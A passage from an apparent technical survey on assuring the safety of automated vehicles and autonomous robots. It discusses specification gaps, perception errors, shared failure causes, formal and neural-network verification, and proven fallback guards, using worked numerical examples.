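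To make a goal such as "do not hit people" testable, engineers refine it into measurable requirements. One of Burton and Herd's examples is to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a limit on how often the error may be larger. A detector could meet this requirement and still be unsafe, because the requirement does not define which objects are hazardous and treats a missed child at the kerb the same as a missed adult behind a fence. For a learned detector, the training images complete the definition. In effect, a pedestrian is whatever people labelled as one, so gaps and labelling mistakes in the images become part of the specification.

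Tests based on the requirements don't reveal what the requirements omit. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes how gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete testing. If nobody thought of low sun on a wet road, no requirement or test covers it, and the system can still pass every test.

The problem also occurs in systems with a narrow task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for the arm, including where it should grasp the debris and how hard it should grip. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limits of the physical hardware.

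Nolte and colleagues point out that any system operating in an open environment needs a careful definition of the situations it may encounter, whether or not it contains AI. Replacing a neural network with readable rules would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but the rules would still have to cover situations that nobody has listed.

### Errors that enter through perception

As the fog example showed, the pedestrian network can calculate correctly and still give a wrong result, because it assumes a 90% detection rate when the real rate has fallen to 50%. Suppose rain has the same effect. A pedestrian is then near in 5.5% of the cases in which the detector reports nothing, and the true probability that the car ahead brakes is

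0.055 × 0.40 + 0.945 × 0.02 ≈ 0.041,

while the network's output is 0.024.

This matters only in some situations. In the earlier example, one braking manoeuvre in five led to a conflict, and the controller kept the probability of a conflict below 1%. At an ordinary crossing in the rain, the true probability of a conflict when no pedestrian is detected is 0.8%, and the calculated one is 0.5%. Both are below the limit, so the car correctly stays at its current distance. Near the school, where a pedestrian is present 30% of the time, the true probability is 1.8%, but the calculated one is only 0.7%. The car therefore fails to drop back when it should, a wrong decision that tests at ordinary crossings would not have revealed.

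Average figures can also hide the problem. If rain falls during 10% of the test drives, the average detection rate is 86%, which may look close enough to 90%. One remedy is to use a separate rate for each set of conditions, and *CUBICS* (2026) presents a way to estimate the performance of learned components according to the situation. The system then has to recognise the conditions correctly, which is another perception task. Engineers also need enough test data for every set of conditions, and the number of sets grows as quickly as the number of situations.

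Self-awareness models have the same weakness. If a faulty pressure sensor makes worn brakes appear to be in good condition, the model will produce the wrong stopping distance even if its capability calculation is correct.

### Causes that several components share

A separate risk model can catch mistakes by the driving function, provided the two don't fail together. Suppose each misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both occur in the same encounter once in a million. Now suppose that one miss in ten comes from a cause that affects both components, such as dirt on a camera they share. Both then miss the pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Tests of each component alone would find one miss in 1,000 in either case, so they can't show whether the second component adds much protection.

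In the architecture that Schneider and colleagues propose, the driving function and the risk management share a perception system. Giving each its own sensors would help, but heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also both miss a person in unusual clothing. Burton and McDermid identify a key difficulty in giving the supervising software a model that detects hazards the supervised software has missed. If the same engineers built both programs from the same understanding of the world, both will lack whatever that understanding omits. Comparing the two won't reveal the omission, so the information has to come from outside the system.

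Dependence can also distort a risk estimate when only one component fails. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of tracking the vehicle ahead, where both the tracking performance and the injuries in a crash can depend on whether that vehicle is a truck or a passenger car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one vehicle in ten is a truck, that tracking fails for 1% of trucks and 0.1% of cars, and that a failure always leads to a collision. Half of the collisions with trucks cause severe injury, compared with a tenth of those with cars. Multiplying the average failure rate of 0.19% by the average injury rate of 14% gives a risk of 0.027%. Calculating the risk for trucks and cars separately and adding the results gives 0.059%, more than twice as much. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them underestimates the risk because tracking fails more often for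 trucks, and collisions with trucks are also more likely to cause severe injury.

### Updates and adaptation

Tests show how one version of a system performed in one period. Burton and Herd list several ways the assumptions behind those tests can become invalid: the environment changes, people adapt the system to other tasks, or experience reveals dangerous conditions that nobody knew about. For instance, a model built before electric scooters became common might predict that a person on the pavement will move 3 metres in the next two seconds, but a person riding a scooter at 20 km/h will move about 11 metres.

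Developers also change the system. Retraining a detector can alter most of its parameters, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. If full validation takes three months and developers release an update every month, the vehicles on the road always run a version that has not been fully validated.

A system that reconfigures itself changes without a new release. If each of six components has four configurations, the software can choose among 4,096 combinations, with nearly 17 million possible transitions between them. Burton and McDermid say that such systems need perpetual assurance, in which evidence of safety keeps accumulating as the system and its surroundings change. They also need compositional assurance, so that engineers can replace one part without validating everything again. Engineers can do this only if they know every way the part affects the others, and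 shared causes make that hard to establish.

*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of researchers in the field, asked what makes uncertainty hard to handle in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. More than half of the participants selected each listed challenge, including providing assurance and integrating machine learning. Seven urged caution about using self-adaptation in such systems at all. The comments included warnings that a learning system may behave incorrectly early in its operation and that learning complicates formal guarantees. These are opinions, but they come from people with an interest in the technology's success. According to Nolte and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, allows separate requirements for systems that retrain during operation.

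### How complexity becomes assurance uncertainty

*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid, Garnett and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for reasoning about how complexity affects safety. Burton developed it further with McDermid and with Herd. In this framework, a system is complex if the interactions between its parts produce behaviour that nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. The system's surroundings and task can also be complex. Complexity leaves engineers with incomplete knowledge, which Burton and McDermid divide into three kinds of uncertainty.

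Specification uncertainty concerns what counts as safe behaviour and which situations the system may meet. Technical uncertainty concerns how the components will perform, including any mismatch between an awareness model and reality. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the safety argument is complete and valid. It can come from weak evidence, faulty reasoning or the other two kinds of uncertainty. For example, engineers who are unsure what safe behaviour is cannot be sure that their argument supports the right claim. The argument can also weaken over time as the system, its surroundings and society's tolerance of risk change.

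Burton and Herd express part of this mathematically. Let *i* be an input, *A* the assumptions about the surroundings, *M* the model and *G* the guarantee that its output must fulfil. Ideally, for every input,

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)).

In other words, whenever the assumptions hold, the output fulfils the guarantee. A learned model will always make some errors, so the practical condition is a probability:

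*P*(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion. This probability depends on how often each input occurs in operation, which nobody knows exactly. Engineers estimate it from a sample of test inputs. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. A detector misses 10% of pedestrians in dry weather and 50% in rain, and the acceptance criterion allows it to miss at most 15% overall. Engineers test it on 10,000 pedestrians, 5% of them in rain. It misses 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.4% to 12.6%, and passes. The operator then uses it in a city where 25% of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, and it misses 20%, which fails the criterion. The confidence interval was narrow and correctly calculated, but it applied only to the mix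 of weather in the test.

To separate such problems, Burton and Herd use the first four levels of a hierarchy of uncertainty by the economist Sheila Dow:

| Level | What is uncertain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the detector finds this particular pedestrian |
| 2 | The value of a measured probability | Whether the miss rate in the test conditions is 11.4% or 12.6% |
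| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Whether the sample contains enough rain |
| 4 | Whether people know the structure behind the data | Whether rain is the cause, or something nobody recorded, such as dirt on the lens |

More test data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4, which have a particularly strong effect on the assurance gap. Engineers therefore have to justify the test sample and the list of relevant factors with qualitative arguments as well as statistics.

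Nolte and colleagues recast assurance uncertainty as residual risk, which engineers can reduce but never remove, because some uncertainty about an open world always remains. This ties the concept to a manufacturer's or regulator's decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it also blurs the distinction between risk and uncertainty about risk. In the rainy city example, discovering the risk changed the uncertainty about it but not the risk itself. A system can also be safe when nobody can show that it is.

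Some learned models can still be assured. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as a continuum. Burton and McDermid note that recognising traffic signs for a speed warning involves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city. Burton and Herd cite earlier work that produced a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function, because the researchers could establish properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty. However, no accepted scale exists for comparing tasks, and Burton and McDermid expect any future criteria to be relative rather than absolute.

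Adler, quoted in a press release carried by the science news service idw (2023), said that the Fraunhofer approach to dynamic risk management worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. Work on complex traffic was still under way. This is the developer's own assessment, but it is consistent with the five obstacles.

### Trapp's levels of awareness

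If complexity makes assurance harder, one response is to limit how much safety reasoning a system does for itself. Mario Trapp, who heads Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, argues for this in Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023). Trapp distinguishes three levels of awareness:

| Level | What the system can change | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Components, algorithms and parameters | The permitted variants, the safety requirements and the risk analysis |
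| Requirements | The safety requirements themselves | The rules for changing them, and what risk is acceptable |
| Risk | Its judgement of what risk is acceptable | Only the most general goals |

Any adaptation requires at least awareness at the architecture level. In one of Trapp's examples, a car drives into a cold, foggy valley, and the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning loses its calibration. The software replaces the sensor with an estimate from other data. The estimate is less accurate, so the components that use it also have to adapt, which leads to a chain of changes.

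Trapp illustrates the requirements level with a small driverless bus in a crowd. Above 5 km/h, the bus stops when pedestrians come too close. If the same requirement applied from a standstill, the bus might never start again, so it switches to a safety concept in which it monitors whether people are paying attention and edges forward into gaps as they move aside. The two concepts need different sensors and limits, so the system has to choose its safety requirements before it can choose a configuration.

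At the risk level, a system would decide for itself whether it was safe enough. Trapp found no existing approach that does this, although some have names such as "dynamic risk assessment". Software may calculate the probability of a collision, but engineers have decided that acting on the result leads to an acceptable risk. In the pedestrian example, the controller applies a 1% limit that people chose.

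Trapp argues that each step towards letting a system judge risk makes it more flexible and gives it more responsibility, but makes assurance less likely to succeed. If the system has a fixed set of variants, engineers can examine each one. If its requirements can change, engineers have to verify the rules that produce those requirements. If it judges acceptable risk, they have to verify that judgement, for which they need their own standard of acceptable risk. But they could build that standard into the system as a rule, which removes much of the reason for delegating the judgement. Trapp concludes that human engineers should continue to decide what risk is acceptable.

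Schneider and colleagues expect that engineers can build the capability assessment part of dynamic risk management to a high level of integrity with ordinary methods, because ConSerts add only simple logic to a conventional safety argument. In their view, risk assessment may require AI models, and it is an open question whether any safety measures for these models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

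The levels don't capture every source of difficulty, though. A low level of awareness limits how much reasoning engineers have to verify, but it doesn't make the inputs reliable. A ConSert whose condition comes from a neural detector operates at the architecture level but is still affected by the detector's errors. The rule that lets the bus edge forward may be short, but it depends on judging whether a pedestrian is paying attention, which is a hard perception problem.

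Human judgement does not remove specification uncertainty either. Engineers can set the wrong limit, and Burton and McDermid point out that different stakeholders define tolerable risk differently. But when engineers write a limit down, people can examine and dispute it before the vehicle goes into service, and it is clear who is responsible for it.

### The costs of fixed rules

Fixed worst-case rules need the least awareness, but they can also cause harm. Schneider and colleagues warn that overly cautious driving may even reduce safety. The pedestrian example shows one way this could happen. In 1,000 approaches to the crossing, the detector reports a pedestrian 135 times, and 45 of these reports are false alarms. A rule that requires hard braking after every report would make the car brake 45 times for an empty crossing, each time risking a collision from behind.

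The example also shows that there may be no single worst case. The worst case for the pedestrian is that the car fails to brake, while for a driver following closely behind it is that the car brakes suddenly. Kurd and colleagues' jet engine had the same problem, because a margin that protected the engine could deny the pilot thrust in an emergency. When hazards conflict, a fixed rule has to prioritise avoiding one of them, which may be the wrong choice in a particular situation.

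The drawbacks of fixed rules are harder to observe than the failures of an awareness model. Burton and McDermid doubt that monitoring would reveal cases in which developers had left out safe and beneficial behaviour because they could not assure it. An investigation can trace a crash to a wrong estimate of the road surface, but nobody investigates the delays and risky overtaking caused by a car driving more slowly than necessary. A comparison based only on recorded failures will therefore favour fixed rules too much.

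In the stopping example, the context-aware vehicle drove for 10 of its 10,000 hours on wet roads that it had classified as dry. The fixed rule avoids that danger but makes the vehicle unnecessarily cautious for 9,000 dry hours. If this caution adds some risk to each of those hours, then on a rough comparison the context-aware rule is safer overall provided that an hour with too little stopping distance adds less than 900 times that risk. If the model misses one wet hour in ten instead of one in a hundred, the 10 dangerous hours become 100 and the limit falls to 90 times.

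This weakens the case for fixed rules but not Trapp's conclusion. The bus that can't start and the car that brakes too often both need limits that vary with the situation. Engineers can write the rules for varying them, so neither vehicle has to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. But engineers must know the error rate of each vehicle's model well enough to show that varying the limit reduces the total risk, and the five obstacles make that rate hard to establish for complex models.

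## What mathematical proof can establish

A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, whereas a measured error rate depends on a sample that may leave out the situations that matter. Engineers call this use of proof formal verification. In model checking, a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, a person or program writes a logical argument, and a separate program checks each step.

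In April 2024, researchers and industrial engineers gathered at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and discussed what formal methods could do for autonomous systems. According to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), the participants thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely to become feasible, because formal methods are poorly suited to high-dimensional problems. They were more hopeful about proofs about decision-making and path-planning software, and about monitors and wrappers that restrict what a learned component can do.

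### Exhaustive checks of rules

The Conditional Safety Certificate for the two trucks depends on four conditions: the radio delay is below 300 milliseconds, the follower's speed measurement is healthy, and the leader's wheel sensors and engine calculation are each healthy. Each condition is either true or false, so there are 16 combinations. A program can check them all instantly and confirm, for instance, that the follower never gets permission for the small distance unless all four conditions are true.

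Such a check also reveals missing cases. Suppose the engineers write rules for when both of the leader's speed sources are healthy, when only the engine calculation is healthy, and when neither is. The check would show that they left out the case in which only the wheel sensors are healthy. A computer can still check a certificate with 30 facts, which has about a billion combinations.

A ConSert connects its conditions only with AND and OR gates, so changing an input from true to false can never change an output from false to true. This proves, without enumeration, that a monitor's fault report can never lead to a more generous guarantee, whatever the certificate's size. The proof does not help if a monitor reports a broken sensor as healthy.

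Rules that depend on earlier events need a model checker. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies one to the design of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety wrapper between the navigation software and the motors has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. Above one radiation threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a higher one, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode and stops the robot. The wrapper ignores the operator's commands in both Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes.

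The model checker FDR4 examined all 209 states of the wrapper. It showed that the wrapper can never get stuck and never responds to the same events in two different ways. The proof starts from the radiation level that the sensor software reports, so it doesn't cover a faulty sensor.

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) proposes formal risk models that a robot can consult during operation. Each risk factor, such as a possible collision, divides the states of the robot and its surroundings into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. Gleirscher also describes earlier work by Machin and colleagues, who used model checking to check whether a robot could reach a catastrophic state. Their algorithm then found the smallest set of interventions that would lead from a warning state back to a safe one. In Gleirscher's framework, states start unlabelled and engineers mark the dangerous ones as they identify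 them, so a proof that the robot avoids every risky state does not cover dangers that nobody has labelled yet.

The number of states limits all of these methods. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, point out that a check during operation has fewer states to examine, because many values that were open during development are now fixed. In the earlier example of a risk model with 20 three-valued factors, fixing 15 of them leaves only 243 combinations to check. But the vehicle gets those 15 values from its awareness models, and if any of the values is wrong, the software checks the wrong combinations.

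### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker follows every branch of a random process and adds up the probabilities. Abeywickrama and colleagues use one called PRISM for the inspection robot. In their model, each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. If it doesn't, the radiation at the next point has a 2% chance of being critical and an 8% chance of being at warning level.

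The calculation is short if the wrapper always reacts before the next move. After each of the first three moves, the robot continues with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. The probability that it ever enters a forbidden zone is

0.01 × (1 + 0.9702 + 0.9702² + 0.9702³) ≈ 0.038.

The modelled robot completes the mission with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.98³ ≈ 0.904, enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.038, and stops early with probability 0.058. If the chance of a wrong move is 2% instead of 1%, the probability of entering a forbidden zone rises to 0.075. The checker's arithmetic is reliable, but someone has to supply the 1%, which for a real robot would have to come from measurements.

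Someone also has to write the property correctly. One property that Abeywickrama and colleagues list is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The published formula instead requires every mission to eventually reach a state with both warning-level radiation and Caution mode. Most missions in the model never encounter such radiation, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly. A model checker evaluates only the formula it receives, so a person has to check that the formula matches the intention.

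The same framework connects the results to an assurance case. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a program reruns PRISM and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument, with one claim for each property. This keeps outdated PRISM results out of the argument. Engineers still link the FDR4 results by hand. Monitoring during operation and handling learned components are future work.

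### Bounds on a Bayesian network

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities in a Bayesian network, but they can still prove a bound on its output from ranges for those probabilities. For example, they may know only that the detector finds 50% to 90% of pedestrians, depending on the weather, and that a pedestrian is nearby 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the place.

In the pedestrian network, the probability of a conflict after no detection rises with the probability that a pedestrian is near and falls as the detection rate improves. The extreme results therefore lie at the ends of the ranges:

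| Pedestrian near | Detection rate | Conflict after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.8% |

All other combinations within the ranges give a result between these two. The engineers can therefore guarantee that the risk stays below 2%, but not below 1%. They can also work backwards from a limit on risk to a requirement that they can test. With the other numbers unchanged, a guarantee of 1% requires the detector to find at least 81% of pedestrians in all conditions.

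Exact bounds are harder to calculate for larger networks. If one probability increases while the others stay fixed, the output moves in only one direction, so the extremes still lie at the ends of the ranges. But that direction can depend on the other probabilities, so a program may have to try every combination of endpoints. There are about a million combinations for twenty uncertain probabilities and about a trillion for forty. When there are too many to try, a program can calculate approximate bounds, which are wider than necessary but still valid.

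These bounds depend on the arrows in the network being right. For example, a life-size advertisement might cause false alarms in two successive images. If the network treats those errors as independent, widening the ranges for the individual error rates does not account for the connection between them.

### Neural network verification

A trained neural network has no rules that a person can read, but every step of its calculation is known. A program can therefore work out limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny example has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons *p* and *q*, and an output *y*:

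*p* = max(0, *x*),  *q* = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *p* + *q*

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Both *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper limit of 2 for *y*, which is too high to prove the requirement. If the program splits the range of *x* at zero, one of the neurons is zero in each half, and *y* is at most 1 in both. These two calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. However, each split can double the number of cases, so checking a network with thousands of neurons can exceed any time limit.

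Verification tools compete every year on a common set of tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the two latest rounds. The winner both times was α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds and splits on graphics processors. For each task, a tool tries to prove a property or find an input that violates it. Both rounds included these networks:

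| Network's purpose | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting aircraft on a collision course | 13,000 | 5 | Output stays within limits for given ranges of inputs |
| Estimating a component's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Output stays in the expected range, or moves in the right direction |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Small changes to an image don't change the result |
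| Classifying general images | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the result |

These are the tasks that the organisers set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them.

The second network is a self-awareness model. It uses sensor histories to estimate how long a part such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump will last, which could inform pilots during flight. Its properties resemble those a safety engineer would ask for, but the tasks that test its tolerance to disturbances vary only 2 to 16 of its hundreds of inputs.

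The image properties are even narrower, since each concerns one particular image and its near copies. The traffic-sign tasks use three images per network. A proof that a detector still finds one pedestrian after a slight change in brightness does not show that it will find other pedestrians. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists the limited range of properties as a main challenge, alongside scale. A requirement such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is hard to define in terms of pixels.

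One way around this is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. In another competition task, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers vary the scene. The tool must prove that a second network estimates a distance close to the chosen one. This property concerns distance instead of pixels, but it holds only for images the generator can produce, so engineers also need evidence that those images cover what a real camera would record.

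The Dagstuhl participants' doubt therefore looks too strong for small networks with a few measured inputs, but it still applies to networks that process camera images. Ladner and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem despite years of effort.

The tools can also make mistakes. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Many tools reason about exact numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds them. Earlier competition rules allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would be marked correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full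 points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, over two months. Its users have to trust that its reasoning is correct. A theorem prover removes the need for this trust because it checks every step of a proof, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

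### Combining proofs with tests

Most systems contain parts that engineers can prove correct and others they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into components and gives each a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can support a contract with a proof, simulation tests or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The software combines the results and records which evidence supports each claim.

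The main case study is a simplified automatic emergency brake. A radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the software takes the median. The radar's maker guarantees a maximum error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees one if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser estimates are accurate. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so it is also accurate, whatever the camera system outputs.

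The researchers proved this with the theorem prover Lean. The proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. This applies another idea from Dagstuhl, that of treating an AI component as a black box and reasoning about the safety of the whole system.

ScenicProver combines two contracts by adding their probabilities and subtracting one. If the brakes fulfil their contract in at least 99% of situations and the perception system does so in at least 96%, both do so in at least 95%. This holds even if the failures share a cause. ScenicProver also multiplies the confidence levels, so two results with 99.9% confidence give a combined result with 99.8%. This step requires independent evidence. If a flaw in the simulator distorts both sets of tests, the stated confidence is too high.

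After eight hours of simulation, the combined method guaranteed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of situations, compared with 91.55% for whole-system testing. The combined method gave a stronger guarantee after fifteen minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours. In a second case study, in which a drone flew along a wall in wind, proof covered 53% of the situations, and the guarantee improved from 99.61% to 99.81%.

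These results show that proof can save a lot of testing, but the guarantees are weak. A bound of 94.59% allows a violation in about one situation out of 18, which is too many for a real car. The simulated camera system is also very simple. It outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, whereas a real detector can miss a car altogether. Vin and colleagues prove their results only for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

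The researchers wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them in the same way. If writing proofs becomes this quick, most of the remaining work will be choosing the right properties and justifying the assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that when engineers verify different components with different techniques, they also have to make sure that the results concern the same property. ScenicProver handles this by using one formal language for all the contracts, but the general problem remains unsolved.

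### A proven guard for an unproven controller

The median filter limits the effect of a wrong estimate from the camera system. The Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues presented in 1998 for upgrading control software in a running system, similarly limits the effect of errors in a complex controller. The complex controller normally operates the machine, but a monitor switches to a simple, proven controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

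Suppose a complex controller drives a car at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s² or more. The guard checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act. In the worst case, the car accelerates at its maximum of 2 m/s² for 0.6 seconds after a check before it slows down. It travels 15.4 m in that time, reaches 26.2 m/s and needs another 85.8 m to stop. The guard therefore switches to the simple controller if less than 101.2 m is free.

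The proof works from one check to the next. If a check finds enough room, the car can still stop even if the complex controller accelerates as hard as possible until after the next check. If the next check finds too little room, the simple controller takes over and can stop in time because the previous check left it enough room. As long as the car starts with enough room, it never hits the obstacle.

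The proof depends on the maximum acceleration, the minimum braking, the timing of the checks and the measured distance. If any of these is wrong, the proof no longer applies. It doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could be a neural network with a billion parameters.

The distance is the most doubtful of these, because the guard may use the same perception system as the complex controller. If the sensors overestimate the distance by at most 3 m, the guard can allow for the error by switching at 104.2 m. The emergency brake in ScenicProver has a proven filter of this kind, which brakes fully when the measured distance falls below a buffer plus the largest permitted error. Engineers then have to show only that the error in one measurement stays within a known limit, which is much easier than showing that the car interprets the scene correctly. But no margin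 is large enough if the perception system misses the obstacle, because the error then has no limit.

A guard with its own sensors would help. The Dagstuhl participants suggested a checker that compares the combined picture of the surroundings with the sensor data. They also warned engineers not to claim that two channels are diverse without proving they are dissimilar enough.

Stopping is not always safe. When radiation becomes critical, the nuclear inspection robot halts where it is and waits for recovery. Engineers can prove that it will halt and stay there, but this may leave it in the most radioactive part of the building, where someone may have to fetch it. Elsewhere, the same paper describes this mode as an immediate withdrawal, which would be a different design.

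Some machines can't simply stop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land without satellite navigation and without hitting anything, because a collision could in the worst case cause a fire or an explosion. This fallback needs a good estimate of the drone's position, so it is much harder to prove safe than braking.

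Engineers can also prove several fallbacks and let an awareness model choose among them. A car might stop on an open road but keep moving on a level crossing. The choice then becomes safety-critical, and the guard is no longer independent of the awareness model.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

If the car ahead is moving, the guard can take its braking distance into account. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, based their rules on the duty of care in law, as Gleirscher notes. The rules assume that other road users respond properly. The safe following distance is the one the two trucks used:

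*d* = *v t* + *a t*² / 2 + (*v* + *a t*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

In the worst case, the leader brakes at *c* from speed *u*, while the follower accelerates at *a* from speed *v* during its reaction time *t* and then brakes at *b*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The proof compares the speeds of the two vehicles. Suppose the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower (*c* ≥ *b*). Once the follower is faster than the leader, it stays faster until it stops. The gap therefore keeps shrinking until the follower stops, and it is smallest either at the start or when both vehicles stand still. The formula ensures that the gap isn't negative at the end, so the vehicles never collide.

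The proof covers only cases where *c* is at least *b*. Suppose the follower drives at 25 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s². The leader drives at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a distance of 1.6 m, but the follower closes 3 m during its reaction time and hits the leader. A risk model that correctly estimates the leader's weak braking can therefore cause a crash by entering that value in the formula. The guard has to reject any value of *c* below *b*.

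Schneider and colleagues propose that dynamic risk management should adjust the parameters of such rules. Whether this is safe depends on how the system knows the new value. In the next example, both vehicles drive at 25 m/s, the follower can accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader can brake at 8 m/s²:

| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Distance | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 78.1 m | Nothing beyond the worst-case assumptions |
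| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 58.2 m | That it reacts within 0.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 15.9 m | That it reacts within 0.5 s and the road is dry |

A timer can measure the reaction time, and engineers can assure a timer by ordinary methods, but the estimate of road grip comes from a complex model. The engineers could therefore fix the minimum distance at 58.2 m while the timer shows a fast reaction, and let the risk model increase it, for example to 80 m near a school. The guard enforces whichever distance is greater, so the car will keep the proven minimum however wrong the risk model is.

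The price is that the car can't drive closer on a dry road. But the engineers can recover some of the loss without classifying the road. The minimum of 58.2 m combines a follower on a wet road with a leader on a dry one, although both drive on the same road. Suppose the engineers can show that the leader never brakes more than 25% harder than the follower could on the same surface, so *c* is at most 1.25 *b*. The required distance is then

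12.75 + 88 / *b*,

which is largest on the most slippery road. At 4 m/s² it is 34.8 m, and this distance is enough for every better surface too. The engineers have replaced a judgement about the current road with a general claim about tyres and brakes, which they can investigate before the car goes into service.

### Layers of protection

Schneider and colleagues extend this arrangement by putting several complex layers in front of the simple last layer that is responsible for safety. These outer layers may contain learned risk models and supervisors that use AI. They should let the machine perform well while keeping it out of dangerous situations, ideally so reliably that the last layer never has to act. Parts of the dynamic risk management could then be developed without the strict process that standards require for safety functions.

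Later work supports the Dagstuhl participants' hopes for such a last layer, at least on a small scale. Researchers have proved the key properties of the robot's wrapper and the emergency brake's filter, though the robot is an illustrative scenario and the brake exists only in simulation. The participants also saw drawbacks. Protecting learned components with classical ones can build confidence, especially in aviation, but it gives up much of the advantage of learning. A monitor may restrict the system too much, and engineers have to decide whether the monitor or the learned component prevails when their outputs conflict. A rule-based monitor may not be possible for some learned components.

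Safety also depends on the outer layers. Suppose the last layer brakes hard once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these manoeuvres leads to a collision from behind. That is one collision in a million hours. If an update to the outer layers makes the last layer brake ten times as often, the rate rises to one in 100,000 hours, even though the last layer works perfectly every time. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on how often the last layer acts, and that frequency depends on the complex models.

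A last layer that only reacts also can't prevent some accidents. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, the car can't stop in time, because it needs 51.6 m even on a dry road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that others respond properly, so the car may follow its rules and still hit someone. A fixed rule could prevent this only by making the car slow down wherever a pedestrian might appear. A risk model that predicts the pedestrian can slow the car to 14 m/s beforehand, which is slow enough to stop within 20 m. In this case the outer layer prevents the accident, so engineers need evidence that its predictions are good enough.

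## Expert review and causal models as evidence that nothing important is missing

A risk model can slow the car before a pedestrian steps out only if it includes the things that make this likely, such as a crossing, a school or a parked van that hides the kerb. A proof covers the variables in a model and the relations between them, but it can't show that they are the right ones, which is a question of validation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a proposal with the same gap. A verifier checks each action of an AI system against a safety specification, using a world model's predicted outcomes. If the world model omits a hazard, the verifier can approve an action that leads to it.

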